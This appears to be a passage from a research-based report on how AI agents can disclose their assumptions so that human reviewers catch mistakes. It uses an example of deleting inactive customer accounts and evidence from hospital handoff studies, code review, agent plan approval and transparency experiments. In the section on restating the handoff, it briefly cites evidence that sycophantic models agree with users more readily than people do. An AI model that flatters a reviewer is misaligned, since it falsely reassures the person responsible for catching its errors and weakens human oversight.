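| Meaning of "delete" | $1,070 | $4,000 | 27% |
| No duty to keep the accounts | $490 | $5,080 | 9.6% |
| No advance notice | $290 | $5,580 | 5.2% |
| Shared accounts | $40 | $5,880 | 0.7% |

The agent should now leave out the assumption about shared accounts, because including it would do more harm than good if it reduced the value of the other four by even 1%. The agent can put it in an attached record instead. Nobody has measured *d* for assumption notes. If it were as high as the 8.7% from code review, the agent should leave out advance notice too, but a one-line assumption probably takes much less attention than a file of code.

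### Which item to put first

Doctors tend to spend less time on patients who come late in a handoff. In a 2012 study, Michael Cohen and colleagues recorded 23 sessions covering 262 patients in a Canadian intensive care unit, according to the University of Michigan's *Saving lives could start at hospital shift change*. The doctors discussed patients in order of room number, which HealthDay reported had nothing to do with how ill they were. In a typical session of 11 patients, the doctors spent at least 50% longer on the first patient than on the last. Cohen and colleagues cautioned that they had studied only one hospital and one kind of handoff.

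Monard, Carrere and colleagues (2024), in *The portfolio effect*, tested the finding in two intensive care units at a French university hospital. Observers timed 2,485 patient discussions during 169 morning handoffs. Severely ill patients took longer to discuss, but after the researchers adjusted for severity and other differences, discussions in the second half of a handoff were still 35% shorter than those in the first half (95% confidence interval 20% to 49%). The effect appears larger than in Canada, where the gap was between the first and last patients.

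Structured forms might reduce this effect. Abraham found no significant link between a patient's place in the order and the time staff spent on them when staff used either of two forms. But the study covered only 82 patients in eight sessions, had no comparison group without a form, and took place in a unit where staff sometimes ordered patients by how ill they were.

#### What reviewers miss at the end

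Less time doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes, since doctors may have spent too long on the early patients. The best evidence that order affects error detection comes from software. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change with five short files. The researchers put one defect in the first file and another in the last without telling participants, then randomly assigned each person to one of two versions, which had the two defects in opposite positions.

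| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| A condition that missed one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing "break" statement | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |
| Both defects combined | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) |

The difference for the missing "break" could be chance, so position may matter more for some errors than others. Participants also had the first file on screen longer (8.6 minutes on average, versus 6.1 for the last). Yet nearly three quarters said afterwards that position had not affected whether they found the defects. A team therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether the order of its notes matters.

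The effect seems smaller in everyday work. In the projects Rahman and colleagues studied, 56.7% of files listed first later turned out to have a bug, compared with 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. Review tools usually list files alphabetically, so the later files may also be different kinds of files. Moving the riskiest assumption to the top takes little effort, so it is worth doing even if the effect is modest.

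#### Sickest patients first

*A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety* (Ryan, Lynn and colleagues, 2025) tests a routine that does this for patients. The routine, SIPS, has four steps: staff name the sickest patients first, present each patient using ISBAR, set priorities for the coming shift, and finish with a summary by the receiving team. The researchers introduced it in the general surgery departments of two Dublin hospitals. Staff began with the sickest patients in 1 of 25 observed meetings (4%) before the change and in 98.6% afterwards.

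Junior doctors reported a handover-related safety problem on 19.7% of days before the change and 4.6% afterwards. The share of patients with better vital signs 24 hours after the handover rose from 20.0% to 26.8%. Death rates, length of stay and transfers to intensive care stayed about the same, and meetings took no longer. Only about 1% of patients died in either period, so the study had little chance of detecting a difference in deaths.

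These results are encouraging, but they can't be attributed to order alone. Staff also began setting priorities and giving summaries much more often, nearly all of them had training, and more people attended the meetings. The study compared different doctors working in different months, with no separate control group. Days with safety problems fell from 13 to 4, but the doctors who reported the problems knew about the new routine.

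In an assumption note, the assumption with the highest expected saving is the equivalent of the sickest patient. The headings can stay in the same place in every note, while the order of the assumptions changes with the risk. Monard and colleagues advise against always presenting the same patient last, which is also good advice for an agent that does the same job every week. If the legal assumption always came last, the manager might never give it much thought.

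### A complete note

The agent in the account example could send the following note before it deletes anything. The note uses the full wording pattern only for the most important assumption.

> **Needed by 5 p.m. on Thursday:** your approval to delete 4,180 customer accounts, once billing has checked the list. I haven't deleted anything yet.
>
> **Main assumption to check first: what "inactive" means**
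> - Assumed: no login in the past 12 months, but I'm not sure that's what you meant.
> - Seen: the login dates of all 4,180 accounts.
> - Not seen: payments, because I can't open the billing system.
> - Other possible meaning: customers who no longer buy anything.
> - Question for billing: "Which of the 4,180 accounts on the attached list have paid us in the past 12 months?"
> - If any have paid, I'll take them off the list before I delete anything.
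>
> **Other assumptions**
> 1. "Delete" means remove, not suspend. If you'd rather suspend the accounts, I'll do that.
> 2. No law or contract requires us to keep these accounts. I haven't checked, but compliance would know. If one does, I'll leave those accounts alone.
> 3. Customers don't need advance notice. If they do, I'll wait until you've sent it.
>
> If we find a mistake later, the company can restore deleted accounts for 30 days.
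>
> **Attached:** the account list as of 10:15 a.m. on Wednesday, and a record of my checks and two minor assumptions. I'll run the search again before deleting and won't add any accounts without asking you.

Here is a poor version. It has the same content, including what the good version leaves to the attached record:

> On Wednesday at 10:15 a.m. I searched the customer database for inactive accounts. I confirmed that this is the live database, that the search returned every match, that login dates include the mobile app, that the list contains no staff accounts, that the company can restore deleted accounts for 30 days and that the next billing run is this Friday. I counted back 12 months from today, not from the start of the month, and I treated a shared account as active if any of its users had logged in. I assumed that customers don't need advance notice, that no law or contract requires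 us to keep these accounts (I haven't checked, but compliance would know) and that "delete" means remove, not suspend. I also took "inactive" to mean no login in the past 12 months, but you may have meant customers who no longer buy anything. I checked the login dates of all 4,180 accounts but can't see payments in the billing system. Billing could tell you which accounts on the attached list have paid us in the past 12 months. I'll take those off the list, along with any we have to keep. If you'd rather suspend the accounts, I'll do that instead, and if customers need notice, I'll wait for you to send it. I'll run the search again before deleting and won't add any accounts without asking you. I haven't deleted anything yet. Once billing has checked the list, I need your approval by 5 p.m. on Thursday to delete the accounts.

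The poor version is honest and complete, but the definition of "inactive" is the last of its twelve assumptions, almost halfway through the text. By then the manager has read six things that the agent has already confirmed. In the good version, the definition comes straight after the opening request. The experiment by Fregnan and colleagues is the main reason to expect this to help, although they tested code files, not sentences.

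The good version opens with the request for approval, so the manager knows from the start that the agent is waiting to delete 4,180 accounts and can read each assumption with that decision in mind. The poor version opens like a report on finished work and leaves the request until the end, and a busy manager may stop reading before then.

The headings make the payments gap much easier to see. "Not seen: payments" has its own line in the good version, whereas the poor version mentions it in the middle of a sentence that begins with a reassuring check of 4,180 login dates. The good version also gives the question for billing its own line, in words the manager can copy into an email. With the poor version, the manager would have to rewrite the question and might shorten it to "Are these accounts inactive?"

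The good version is about 210 words and the poor one about 260, mostly because the good version moves five confirmed checks and two minor assumptions to the attachment. It keeps one confirmed fact, the 30-day recovery period, because the manager needs it to judge how serious a mistake would be. It also puts the time of the search beside the list, so the manager can see how old the list is. The poor version gives the time at the start, where its connection to the list is easy to miss.

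The good version puts each contingency after its assumption, so a manager who disagrees with an assumption can see at once what the agent will do about it. The poor version puts all four contingencies in one sentence near the end, and the reader has to match them to their assumptions. "I'll take those off the list" is clear enough after the question for billing, but "leave alone any that we have to keep" refers to a legal assumption several sentences earlier.

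## When the note arrives and what the reviewer must do with it

In the account example, the manager receives the full note after the agent has listed the accounts but before it deletes any. The agent could instead disclose its assumptions before it searches the database, or in its final report. Early disclosure saves more work if an assumption is wrong, but the agent knows less then. For instance, it can't yet say that its definition of "inactive" covers 4,180 accounts. In the final report, it can describe everything it did, but the manager may no longer be able to change the result.

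### Errors that build up over a long task

Late disclosure does more harm in a long task because later steps build on earlier mistakes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures this kind of damage with DELEGATE-52, a Microsoft benchmark of editing tasks from 52 professions. In one task, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges them into one ledger in date order. If it does both steps perfectly, it ends up with the original ledger, so the researchers can measure damage without marking by hand. They chained ten such pairs, for 20 steps in all, and tested 19 models. The table shows the three best.

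| Model | Content intact after 2 steps | After 10 steps | After 20 steps | Runs with a severe error by step 10 | By step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 26.6% | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 40.4% | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 42.5% | 55.2% |

On average, these three models lost about 25% of the content over 20 steps. They got through some pairs of steps almost perfectly, then lost 10 points or more in a single pair. These severe errors caused about 80% of the total loss, so a reviewer who looked at only one stretch of the work could easily see nothing wrong. The strongest models also tended to corrupt content more than delete it, and corruption is probably harder to notice.

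Of the runs that had a severe error by step 20, 70% to 81% already had one by step 10. A review at step 10 could therefore have stopped a lot of later work from building on a damaged document, but only if the reviewer noticed the damage. Laban and colleagues did not test human review.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that commercial systems can reduce these errors by verifying their work. On average, models lost less than 1% of the content in Python code. Newer models probably do better generally, since OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% with GPT-4o to 71.5% with GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

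An assumption note would not have caught most of these errors, because a model can't report damage to a ledger that it hasn't detected. Comparing the files before and after each step would work better. But wrong assumptions spread through a task in much the same way. Suppose the manager had also told the agent to cancel the inactive customers' subscriptions and send them a farewell email. Both steps would use the same list of 4,180 accounts, and the emails could not be taken back even if someone later restored the accounts.

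### Approving a plan before it runs

The earliest form of disclosure is usually a plan that the user approves. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) examines how well people judge such plans. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and setting an alarm. Three of the agent's plans were sound and three were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct each action as it came up, do both or do neither.

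Among participants who could not edit the plans, 79% to 97% trusted a flawed plan to produce a correct result, depending on the task and the group. Some of that trust was reasonable, because in a credit card task the agent succeeded in 78% of fully automatic runs despite a flaw in the plan.

The currency task is a clearer case of unearned trust. The user wanted two exchanges, and the plan put both into one step, although a tutorial had explained that the agent could carry out only one action per step. Every run failed unless someone edited the plan, yet 80% to 89% of the participants who couldn't edit it trusted it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research suggesting that experienced developers also take an agent's plan at face value, treating it as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

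Editing raised the success rate in the currency task only to between 10% and 13%. In the alarm task, where the agent's plans were already good, users' edits lowered the success rate from 95% to 75%. A reviewer who has to change something may replace a correct assumption with a wrong one.

Users who watched the agent work caught some mistakes that no plan could have shown. In a travel task, the plan was sound, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that broke the user's instructions. When users could correct its actions, the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. Across all six tasks, however, neither kind of involvement reliably improved results, and both took more effort. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Current models probably write plans with fewer flaws, but their flawed plans may be more convincing.

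In the account example, a plan might read "find the inactive accounts, confirm that we can restore them, delete them". This looks careful, and a manager could approve it without learning what the agent means by "inactive". The first step should read "find accounts with no login in the past 12 months".

### Checkpoints and final reports

Checkpoints let the user correct an agent partway through a task. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants monitored agents and repaired their mistakes, sometimes at checkpoints and sometimes only at the end. The researchers used a mathematical model to place the checkpoints where they would save the most time. Tasks took about 14% less time with checkpoints, and 81% of participants preferred them.

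A simplified calculation shows how often an agent should stop. Suppose a check takes *c* minutes, redoing a step takes *r* minutes, and each step has a small chance *p* of going wrong. The user checks every *m* steps, finds any mistake and has the agent redo everything from that point. The average time lost per step is then roughly:

*c* / *m* + *p* × *r* × (*m* + 1) / 2

The first term is the time spent checking and the second is the time spent redoing work. The total is lowest when

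*m* = √(2*c* / (*p* × *r*))

If a check takes two minutes, redoing a step takes five, and each step has a 5% chance of error, the agent should stop for a check every four steps. If the chance of error were a quarter of that, it should stop every eight.

This calculation assumes that the user finds every mistake, which is doubtful when the mistake is a wrong assumption. It also doesn't hold when nobody can undo a step, because the loss is then much more than a few minutes of rework. The agent should stop before any such step, even if it checked in recently.

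Listing assumptions at the end of a task may make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed people a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions as they looked for errors in the agent's answers to questions. They found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. This is one of the closest tests of an assumption note so far, and it suggests that reviewers need to do more than read the note.

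For the account deletion, the agent should ask what "inactive" means before it searches, if the manager is available. It should still send the full note once it has the list, because the manager may notice a mistake only when they see the number of accounts. A manager who expected to lose about 1,000 customers would probably question a list of 4,180. The final report then only needs to include what the agent deleted, whether anything changed after the approval, and the last day for restoring an account.

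### Restating the handoff

A manager who receives the note at the right moment can still approve it without thinking. Hospitals have a similar problem when the doctor taking over only listens, and synthesis by receiver, the last part of I-PASS, is meant to prevent it:

1. The outgoing doctor finishes describing the patient.
2. The incoming doctor restates, in their own words, what is wrong with the patient, what they need to do and what might change during the shift.
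3. The incoming doctor asks about anything that is unclear.
4. The outgoing doctor corrects mistakes and adds anything missing, until they agree.

The I-PASS studies in hospitals don't isolate the effect of this step, because they tested it only as part of the whole programme.

Restating a handoff shows whether the receiver understood the sender, but not whether the sender was right. A doctor can accurately restate a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, the manager could write, "You'll delete 4,180 accounts with no login in the past 12 months," which restates the plan accurately but only repeats the agent's assumption.

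The manager should instead describe what will happen to the customers, for example, "You'll delete people who have stopped buying from us." The agent can then point out that it selected accounts by login date and has not seen any payments. This works only if the agent is willing to disagree. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites evidence that sycophantic models endorse what people say more often than other people do. An agent that replied "That's right" would make the step worse than useless, because it would reassure the manager.

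### Deciding before seeing the answer

Reviewers could also commit to their own answer before they see the agent's. One reason to try this is that students in the Basel trial who heard a wrong diagnosis first did much worse than those who heard none.

A "cognitive forcing function" is a step that makes people stop and think before they accept an AI's answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which such steps reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's answer did. People made better decisions, but they often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome, which is a drawback for anything a reviewer has to do every day.

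Ghosh and colleagues then tested a review step aimed at assumptions. They asked 214 people to review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. After a first look, one group had to pick a step in the plan and identify what the AI had assumed there. A second group had to say what would happen if the most important step failed, a third did both, and a control group only clicked "Proceed".

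The group that looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often. The difference was significant compared with the people who imagined a failed step, but not compared with those who just clicked. However, in an analysis that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group had 55% lower odds of giving accurate feedback than the control group. The paper's conclusion that the assumptions question reduces overreliance most effectively seems too strong given these results.

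The question may also have been too easy, because participants could choose from assumptions that a language model had written, and any choice let them continue. Some people still found it useful. In separate interviews, one participant had felt unsure how to start checking a draft until the question led them to a step that relied on information nobody had supplied.

For the account deletion, an open question about the customers is probably better than a menu of possible assumptions. Before showing the list, the agent could ask, "Who should lose their account, and who must keep it?" If the manager writes "keep anyone who still pays us", the conflict with a list based only on logins is easy to see.

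### Bringing in a second person

The most convincing evidence for an active check comes from emergency medicine. *Cross-checking to reduce adverse events resulting from medical errors* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) explains that emergency patients often have only one physician, so they miss the ward rounds and handovers that give other patients a second look. The paper's trial, CHARMED, tested whether regular conversations between physicians could make up for this.

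Six emergency departments in France each spent one ten-day period with cross-checks and another without, in random order. In the cross-check period, physicians briefly presented their patients to a colleague three times a day and received feedback. The researchers randomly sampled 14 adult patients a day from each department, 1,680 in total, and looked for adverse events, which they defined to include near misses as well as serious harm. The people who identified the events did not know which routine the department was using.

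In *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018), 54 of 840 patients (6.4%) had an adverse event with cross-checks, compared with 90 of 840 (10.7%) without them. That is a 40% reduction (95% confidence interval 12% to 59%), or one fewer event for every 24 patients. Most of the reduction was in near misses, which fell by 47%. Preventable serious harm fell by 29%, but the uncertainty range includes an 18% increase.

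The trial is better evidence for cross-checking than the I-PASS studies are for synthesis by receiver, because it was randomised and tested cross-checking on its own. But we can't tell from it which part of the conversation helped. The second physician may have spotted mistakes, or the first may have noticed them while preparing to present the case.

The presentations were brief, which suits a setting where physicians must decide quickly with incomplete information, as ACEP Now's *Cross Checking Between Emergency Physicians Reduces Adverse Events* explains. The agent in the account example also has incomplete information, because it can't see payments.

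An emergency physician can question almost any part of a colleague's case, but a second manager might know no more about the invoice customers than the first. So the second person in the account example should be someone from billing, who can compare the list with payments.

### What happens when software writes the notes

Reviewers who don't produce any of the work may also remember less of it. Huang, Jelich and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, interviewed 17 family physicians in the Toronto area who had used ambient scribes, tools that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Five said the scribes had weakened their recall of patients. One of them thought taking notes had helped fix the details in memory. Typing had also exposed gaps, because an unusually short note was a sign that the physician had forgotten to ask something.

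All 17 physicians in the study described the burden of finding and correcting errors in their notes, which they often had to do from memory after the patient had left. One couldn't always tell whether the scribe had invented a detail or had picked up something the physician missed. These are impressions from a small group using 2024 tools, and the study didn't test anyone's memory.

The scribes also left out things that nobody needed to say aloud. One physician discussed weight loss, nutrition and blood pressure with a patient who had metastatic cancer, and the cancer did not appear in the note. Likewise, everyone in billing knows about the invoice customers, so nobody thinks to mention them to the agent.

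Software could help by listing what a handoff has not covered. In *Exploring Ambient Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Learning and Feedback* (2026), Jalilian, Barra and colleagues built an assistant that listens to practice handoffs from the operating room to intensive care, writes a structured note and shows which of 38 checklist items nobody discussed.

The researchers first read five scripted handoffs aloud and found 18 errors in the resulting notes, with at least one in each. Seven were wrong entries, such as ephedrine in place of phenylephrine, a different drug. Five were omissions, and three were details under the wrong heading. The other three were additions, as when the assistant changed "minimal" blood loss to "minimal (~50 mL)".

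A list of gaps can leave out wrong entries. The assistant marks an item as missed only if its field is empty or says "N/A", so an incorrect drug name counts as covered. An agent that checked its own assumption note this way would find that it had defined "inactive" and report no gap, even if the definition was wrong.

Twenty trainees, working in pairs, then tried one simulated handoff with the assistant and another with a paper checklist. The assistant scored 7.1 points lower than the checklist on a 100-point usability scale (the paper misprints this difference as 2.9), but neither this difference nor the difference in workload was statistically significant. Jalilian and colleagues could not tell whether the assistant made handoffs more complete, because the trainees followed their scripts so closely that they left out very little. Trainees generally agreed that the note and the list of missed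 items helped them see strengths and weaknesses in their communication, but the study doesn't show that they would make fewer mistakes with real patients.

### What the manager should do

The account deletion could include the following steps. The times are rough guesses.

| When | Action | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The manager writes down who should lose their account and who must keep it. | 2 minutes |
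| After reading the note | The manager describes what will happen to these customers, and the agent points out anything that doesn't match. | 2 minutes |
| Before approval | Billing compares the list with payments and returns the accounts that have paid. | 15 minutes |
| Before deletion | The manager approves the corrected list. | 1 minute |

These steps can catch the mistake in different ways. If the manager starts by writing "customers who have left us", the agent can ask how to recognise them and learn that it needs payment records. If the manager writes "people who never log in", the agent will build the wrong list with the manager's approval. The manager's description may well repeat the error, but billing would still find the 212 customers. If the team has time for only one step, it should keep the billing check, because that check doesn't depend on the manager's memory.

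In the earlier ranking, the definition of "inactive" carries an expected loss of $8,000 (40% of $20,000) if nobody checks it. If the whole routine costs $40 in staff time, it pays for itself by raising the chance of catching the mistake by half a percentage point. For the assumption about shared accounts, which has an expected loss of only $100, the routine would have to raise that chance by 40 points. The manager should therefore run the routine for the main assumption and only read the others.

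The bigger danger is that the steps become routine. A manager can tick a box labelled "I have read the assumptions" in a second, and after a few weeks may do so without reading them. A written answer takes more thought, but people can paste in last month's. A list of paying customers from billing is harder to fake, especially if the agent won't delete anything until it has the file.

The experiments provide little evidence of how long people would keep this up. Participants in the study by Ghosh and colleagues often examined more steps of a plan than required, but their sessions lasted about an hour and they could earn a bonus for good feedback. The CHARMED physicians cross-checked patients for only ten days in each department.

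So the agent should ask for this effort rarely. Suppose the company deletes inactive accounts every month, and the manager and billing agree that "inactive" means no login and no payment for 12 months. The agent can save that definition and stop asking about it. If it usually finds about 150 accounts, it can send 160 for ordinary approval. It should ask the manager and billing to check again if it finds 1,500 or if the company changes how it records payments.

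## Showing the agent's working alongside the note

The note for the account deletion is about 210 words long, but the agent could also show the manager its plan, its reasons for each step, its confidence in the result and a trace of every query it ran. A manager who saw all of this might spot the wrong definition of "inactive" sooner, or might spend so long reading that they never contact billing.

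### Three levels of transparency

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, faced the same choice with robots and automated planners. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model of what such a system should show the person supervising it. They adapted it from Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people first perceive what is around them, then understand what it means, and then predict what will happen next. The model has a level of information to support each of these:

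- Level 1 is what the agent is doing: its current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is why: its reasoning and the constraints it considered.
- Level 3 is what it expects to happen: the likely consequences, the chance of success and how uncertain those predictions are.

In the account example, "I'll delete 4,180 accounts with no login in the past 12 months" is level 1. "I used login dates because I can't open the billing system" is level 2, and "these customers will lose access, but the company can restore their accounts for 30 days" is level 3. The assumption note already includes some information from each level. A wrong assumption at one level can distort the next. If the agent wrongly assumes that the 4,180 customers have left, it will probably predict that nobody will complain.

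A display doesn't always need all three levels. Chen, Procci and colleagues suggest that someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. They expected extra information to increase workload, because people have to read it, though good design could offset some of the increase.

They did not expect transparency to increase trust. If an agent is unreliable, people who can see how it works should trust it less. The goal is for people to accept the agent's good advice and reject its bad advice, so an experiment has to count how often they do each.

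### The convoy experiments

Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, counted both in two experiments, each with 60 people. Participants guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for threats and answering questions from their command. Over three missions, an agent called RoboLeader recommended 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander confirmed or ruled out activity along the route, and some of these meant participants should reject the agent's advice.

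The researchers randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of the agent's messages. One version gave only the recommendation, a second added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of the information behind the reason. In the first experiment, the map showed possible hazards only on the convoy's current route. In the second experiment, it also showed hazards on the alternative route, and the reasons were longer because they explained how the agent had weighed each hazard.

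| Hazards on the map | Agent's message | Wrong advice accepted (out of 6) | Good advice rejected (out of 12) | Correct decisions (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current route | Recommendation only | 3.25 | 0.85 | 14.1 |
| Current route | With a reason | 1.14 | 1.10 | 15.7 |
| Current route | With a reason and its age | 2.65 | 0.75 | 14.7 |
| Both routes | Recommendation only | 1.00 | 3.75 | 13.2 |
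| Both routes | With a reason | 0.90 | 3.80 | 13.3 |
| Both routes | With a reason and its age | 1.50 | 3.10 | 13.4 |

In the first experiment, adding a reason raised the detection rate from 46% to 81%, and participants rejected hardly any more of the good advice. Adding the age of the information undid most of this gain, so even a short, true detail can make a display worse. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous because participants couldn't easily tell whether a four-hour-old report still mattered.

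The group that saw a reason without its age made the best decisions but trusted the agent least. On a scale from 12 to 84, its average trust was 54.4, compared with 58.6 for the group that saw only the recommendation and 61.6 for the group that saw a reason and its age. Only the difference between 54.4 and 61.6 was statistically significant. The group with the best decisions also rated the system as clearly less usable than the other two did. A team that chooses a display by asking its reviewers which they prefer might well pick one that helps them less.

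In the second experiment, reasons made no clear difference. Participants who could see hazards on both routes accepted only about one wrong recommendation in six, even when they were given no reason. But they also rejected 31% of the good advice, compared with 7% in the first experiment, and made slightly fewer correct decisions overall. The extra information seems to have made them more sceptical without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Comparisons between the two experiments are less reliable than those within each one, because the researchers did not randomly assign participants to the experiments.

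A third of RoboLeader's advice was wrong. People who rarely see their agent make a mistake might pay less attention to its reasons.

### Later studies of the model

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews several tests of the model and was written by researchers who had worked on it. In a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues, college students reviewed plans that an agent suggested for a group of unmanned vehicles. They made the best decisions when they saw all three levels, without taking longer or reporting more workload. Stowers and colleagues repeated the study with a slightly different display, and participants again performed best with the fullest version, which also showed how uncertain the agent was. Their workload did not increase, but they took longer to respond.

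Subjective trust rose with transparency in both studies, unlike in the first convoy experiment. That isn't necessarily a problem, because participants' decisions improved too. But it means a change in trust, up or down, doesn't show whether people are catching more errors.

The basis of people's trust in an agent may also affect whether they catch its errors. *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* describes a study by Hussein and colleagues with a simulated swarm of drones. Trust based mainly on the agent's reliability made people rely on it more, while trust based on transparency led them to make more correct rejections.

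*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) is the broadest review. It covers 17 experiments, about half of them military and eight using the three-level model. Overall, the results favoured transparency, and it increased workload in only two experiments. In three experiments, people judged an agent's proposals more accurately when they saw more of its working. Their task was close to what a reviewer does with an assumption note.

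The results were weaker when people only watched a system run. In one experiment, licensed nuclear operators monitored automation that was starting up a whole plant. When they had extra displays showing what the automation was doing, they checked less information about the plant and noticed fewer deviations in it. A detailed live view of an agent's work could similarly lead a reviewer to watch the agent instead of checking the accounts.

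Twelve of the 17 experiments used people who were not experts in the task, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution about the smaller studies.

### MUSE and the long trace

RoboLeader could explain itself in a sentence, but a language-model agent can produce thousands of words of code, tool output and reasoning. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make such a record readable. Their system, MUSE, is a second agent that reads a data science agent's log while that agent works and divides it into stages such as data cleaning and modelling. A slider lets the user see each stage at five levels of detail, from a title and short summary to the raw code and output. MUSE also flags suspicious steps, explains each warning, and offers ways to check or repair the step.

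The study was small, with 15 participants, nine of whom had less than five years of training in computer science or experience in building agents. They were split into three groups of five, each using a different interface. The first interface showed the raw log. The second was based on DiLLS, an earlier system that summarises an agent's activity in three layers. This interface showed warnings from the same detector as MUSE, but users had to open other programs to investigate or fix them. The third was MUSE. Everyone had 30 minutes for each of two tasks, such as predicting which customers would cancel a subscription. A task counted as a success only if the researchers found no mistakes in the finished analysis.

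| | Raw log | DiLLS | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time per task | 26.2 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 17.0 minutes |
| Confidence in the result (out of 7) | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Warnings fixed per person | No warnings shown | 0.8 | 2.8 |

Layered summaries probably help people work faster than a raw log does. MUSE was faster than the raw log by a statistically significant margin, but not clearly faster than DiLLS. All seven failures lasted the full 30 minutes, so people with the raw log may have run out of time instead of missing mistakes. The raw-log group's five failures came from its three novices, while its two experts succeeded at all four of their tasks. A raw trace may be good enough for a reviewer who reads code every day.

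#### Confidence, trust and errors found

Users' confidence was a poor guide to their success. People who used DiLLS were less confident than those with the raw log but succeeded far more often. MUSE users were much more confident than DiLLS users and clearly trusted the system more, but their success rate was the same. The groups are too small to rule out a real difference in success.

The warnings are better evidence that MUSE helps with errors, because its users fixed more than three times as many flagged problems as DiLLS users did. But software had found these problems for them, and the study did not measure how many errors people noticed on their own or how often they missed an error that produced no warning.

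The kinds of warnings people ignored matter most for assumption notes. Unverified assumptions about the data, such as how the agent had interpreted a column, accounted for 56% of all warnings. Users responded to warnings about interpretation with only two requests to revise a step and one question. They asked for seven revisions after warnings about the agent's method, such as testing its model on only one split of the data. Chen, Tong and colleagues suggest that people act on warnings with an obvious fix but leave alone those that require knowledge of the subject.

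The definition of "inactive" is a matter of interpretation, so reviewers might treat a warning beside it the same way. If the warning is only "the agent did not verify what 'inactive' means", the manager has to work out what to do. "Ask billing which of these accounts have paid" gives them a fix as concrete as testing the model again.

### Checking has to be cheaper than redoing the work

A reviewer who isn't sure about an agent's result can accept it, redo the work or check the explanation. If checking takes as long as redoing the work, the explanation saves nothing, and a busy reviewer will probably just accept the result. An explanation is useful when two conditions hold:

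*v* < *r* and *v* < *p* × *k* × *L*

Here *v* is the cost of checking the result with the explanation, *r* is the cost of redoing the work, *p* is the chance that the result is wrong, *k* is the chance that the check would reveal the mistake, and *L* is the loss that catching the mistake would prevent. Checking is better than redoing the work when the first condition holds, and better than accepting the result unchecked when the second holds.

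Full traces often fail the first condition. The Magentic-One log about two presidents' birthplaces would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute, and most people could look up the answer faster.

A check can also be quick but unlikely to reveal the mistake. The table shows the manager's options in the account example, with rough guesses of how long each takes.

| Option | Time | Would it reveal the 212 invoice customers? |
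|---|---|---|
| Look up all 4,180 accounts in both systems | About 70 hours, at a minute each | Yes |
| Read the full trace | 30 minutes | Only if the manager remembers them |
| Read the agent's reason for using login dates | 1 minute | Only if the manager remembers them |
| Have billing compare the list with payments | 15 minutes | Yes |

The agent's reason is still worth a quick read, because it might remind the manager of the invoice customers. But it can't replace the comparison in billing.

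Recent experiments with language models mostly fit this account. In the 2026 puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people accepted far fewer wrong choices when they also saw a precise description of the piece or a view of the board. They knew which piece they wanted, so both additions made checking easier. But seeing the board made them reject more correct choices, as in the second convoy experiment.

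Explanations helped less when people couldn't easily check them. The uncertainty scores that Villavicencio and colleagues tested in 2026 did not reliably improve accuracy, and a score gives readers nothing to compare with what they know. The list of assumptions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, also from 2026, made people faster but not more accurate. Perhaps it made the work easier to read without making individual assumptions easier to test.

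The first convoy experiment also fits this explanation. Participants could compare "dense fog ahead" with the commander's messages, but they had nothing to compare the age of the report with. None of these experiments varied the effort of checking on its own, so the explanation is plausible but not proven. Easier checks also wouldn't help with missing information, because readers can't check a step that was left out. People often overlooked missing information in the 2025 experiment by Park and colleagues.

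### What deployed agents let users see

A team can show only what its product makes available. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents, including chat assistants, browser agents and business automation platforms. They used public documentation, plus demos and accounts where possible, and gave developers four weeks to correct the entries. The data go up to the end of 2025, so some products have probably changed since.

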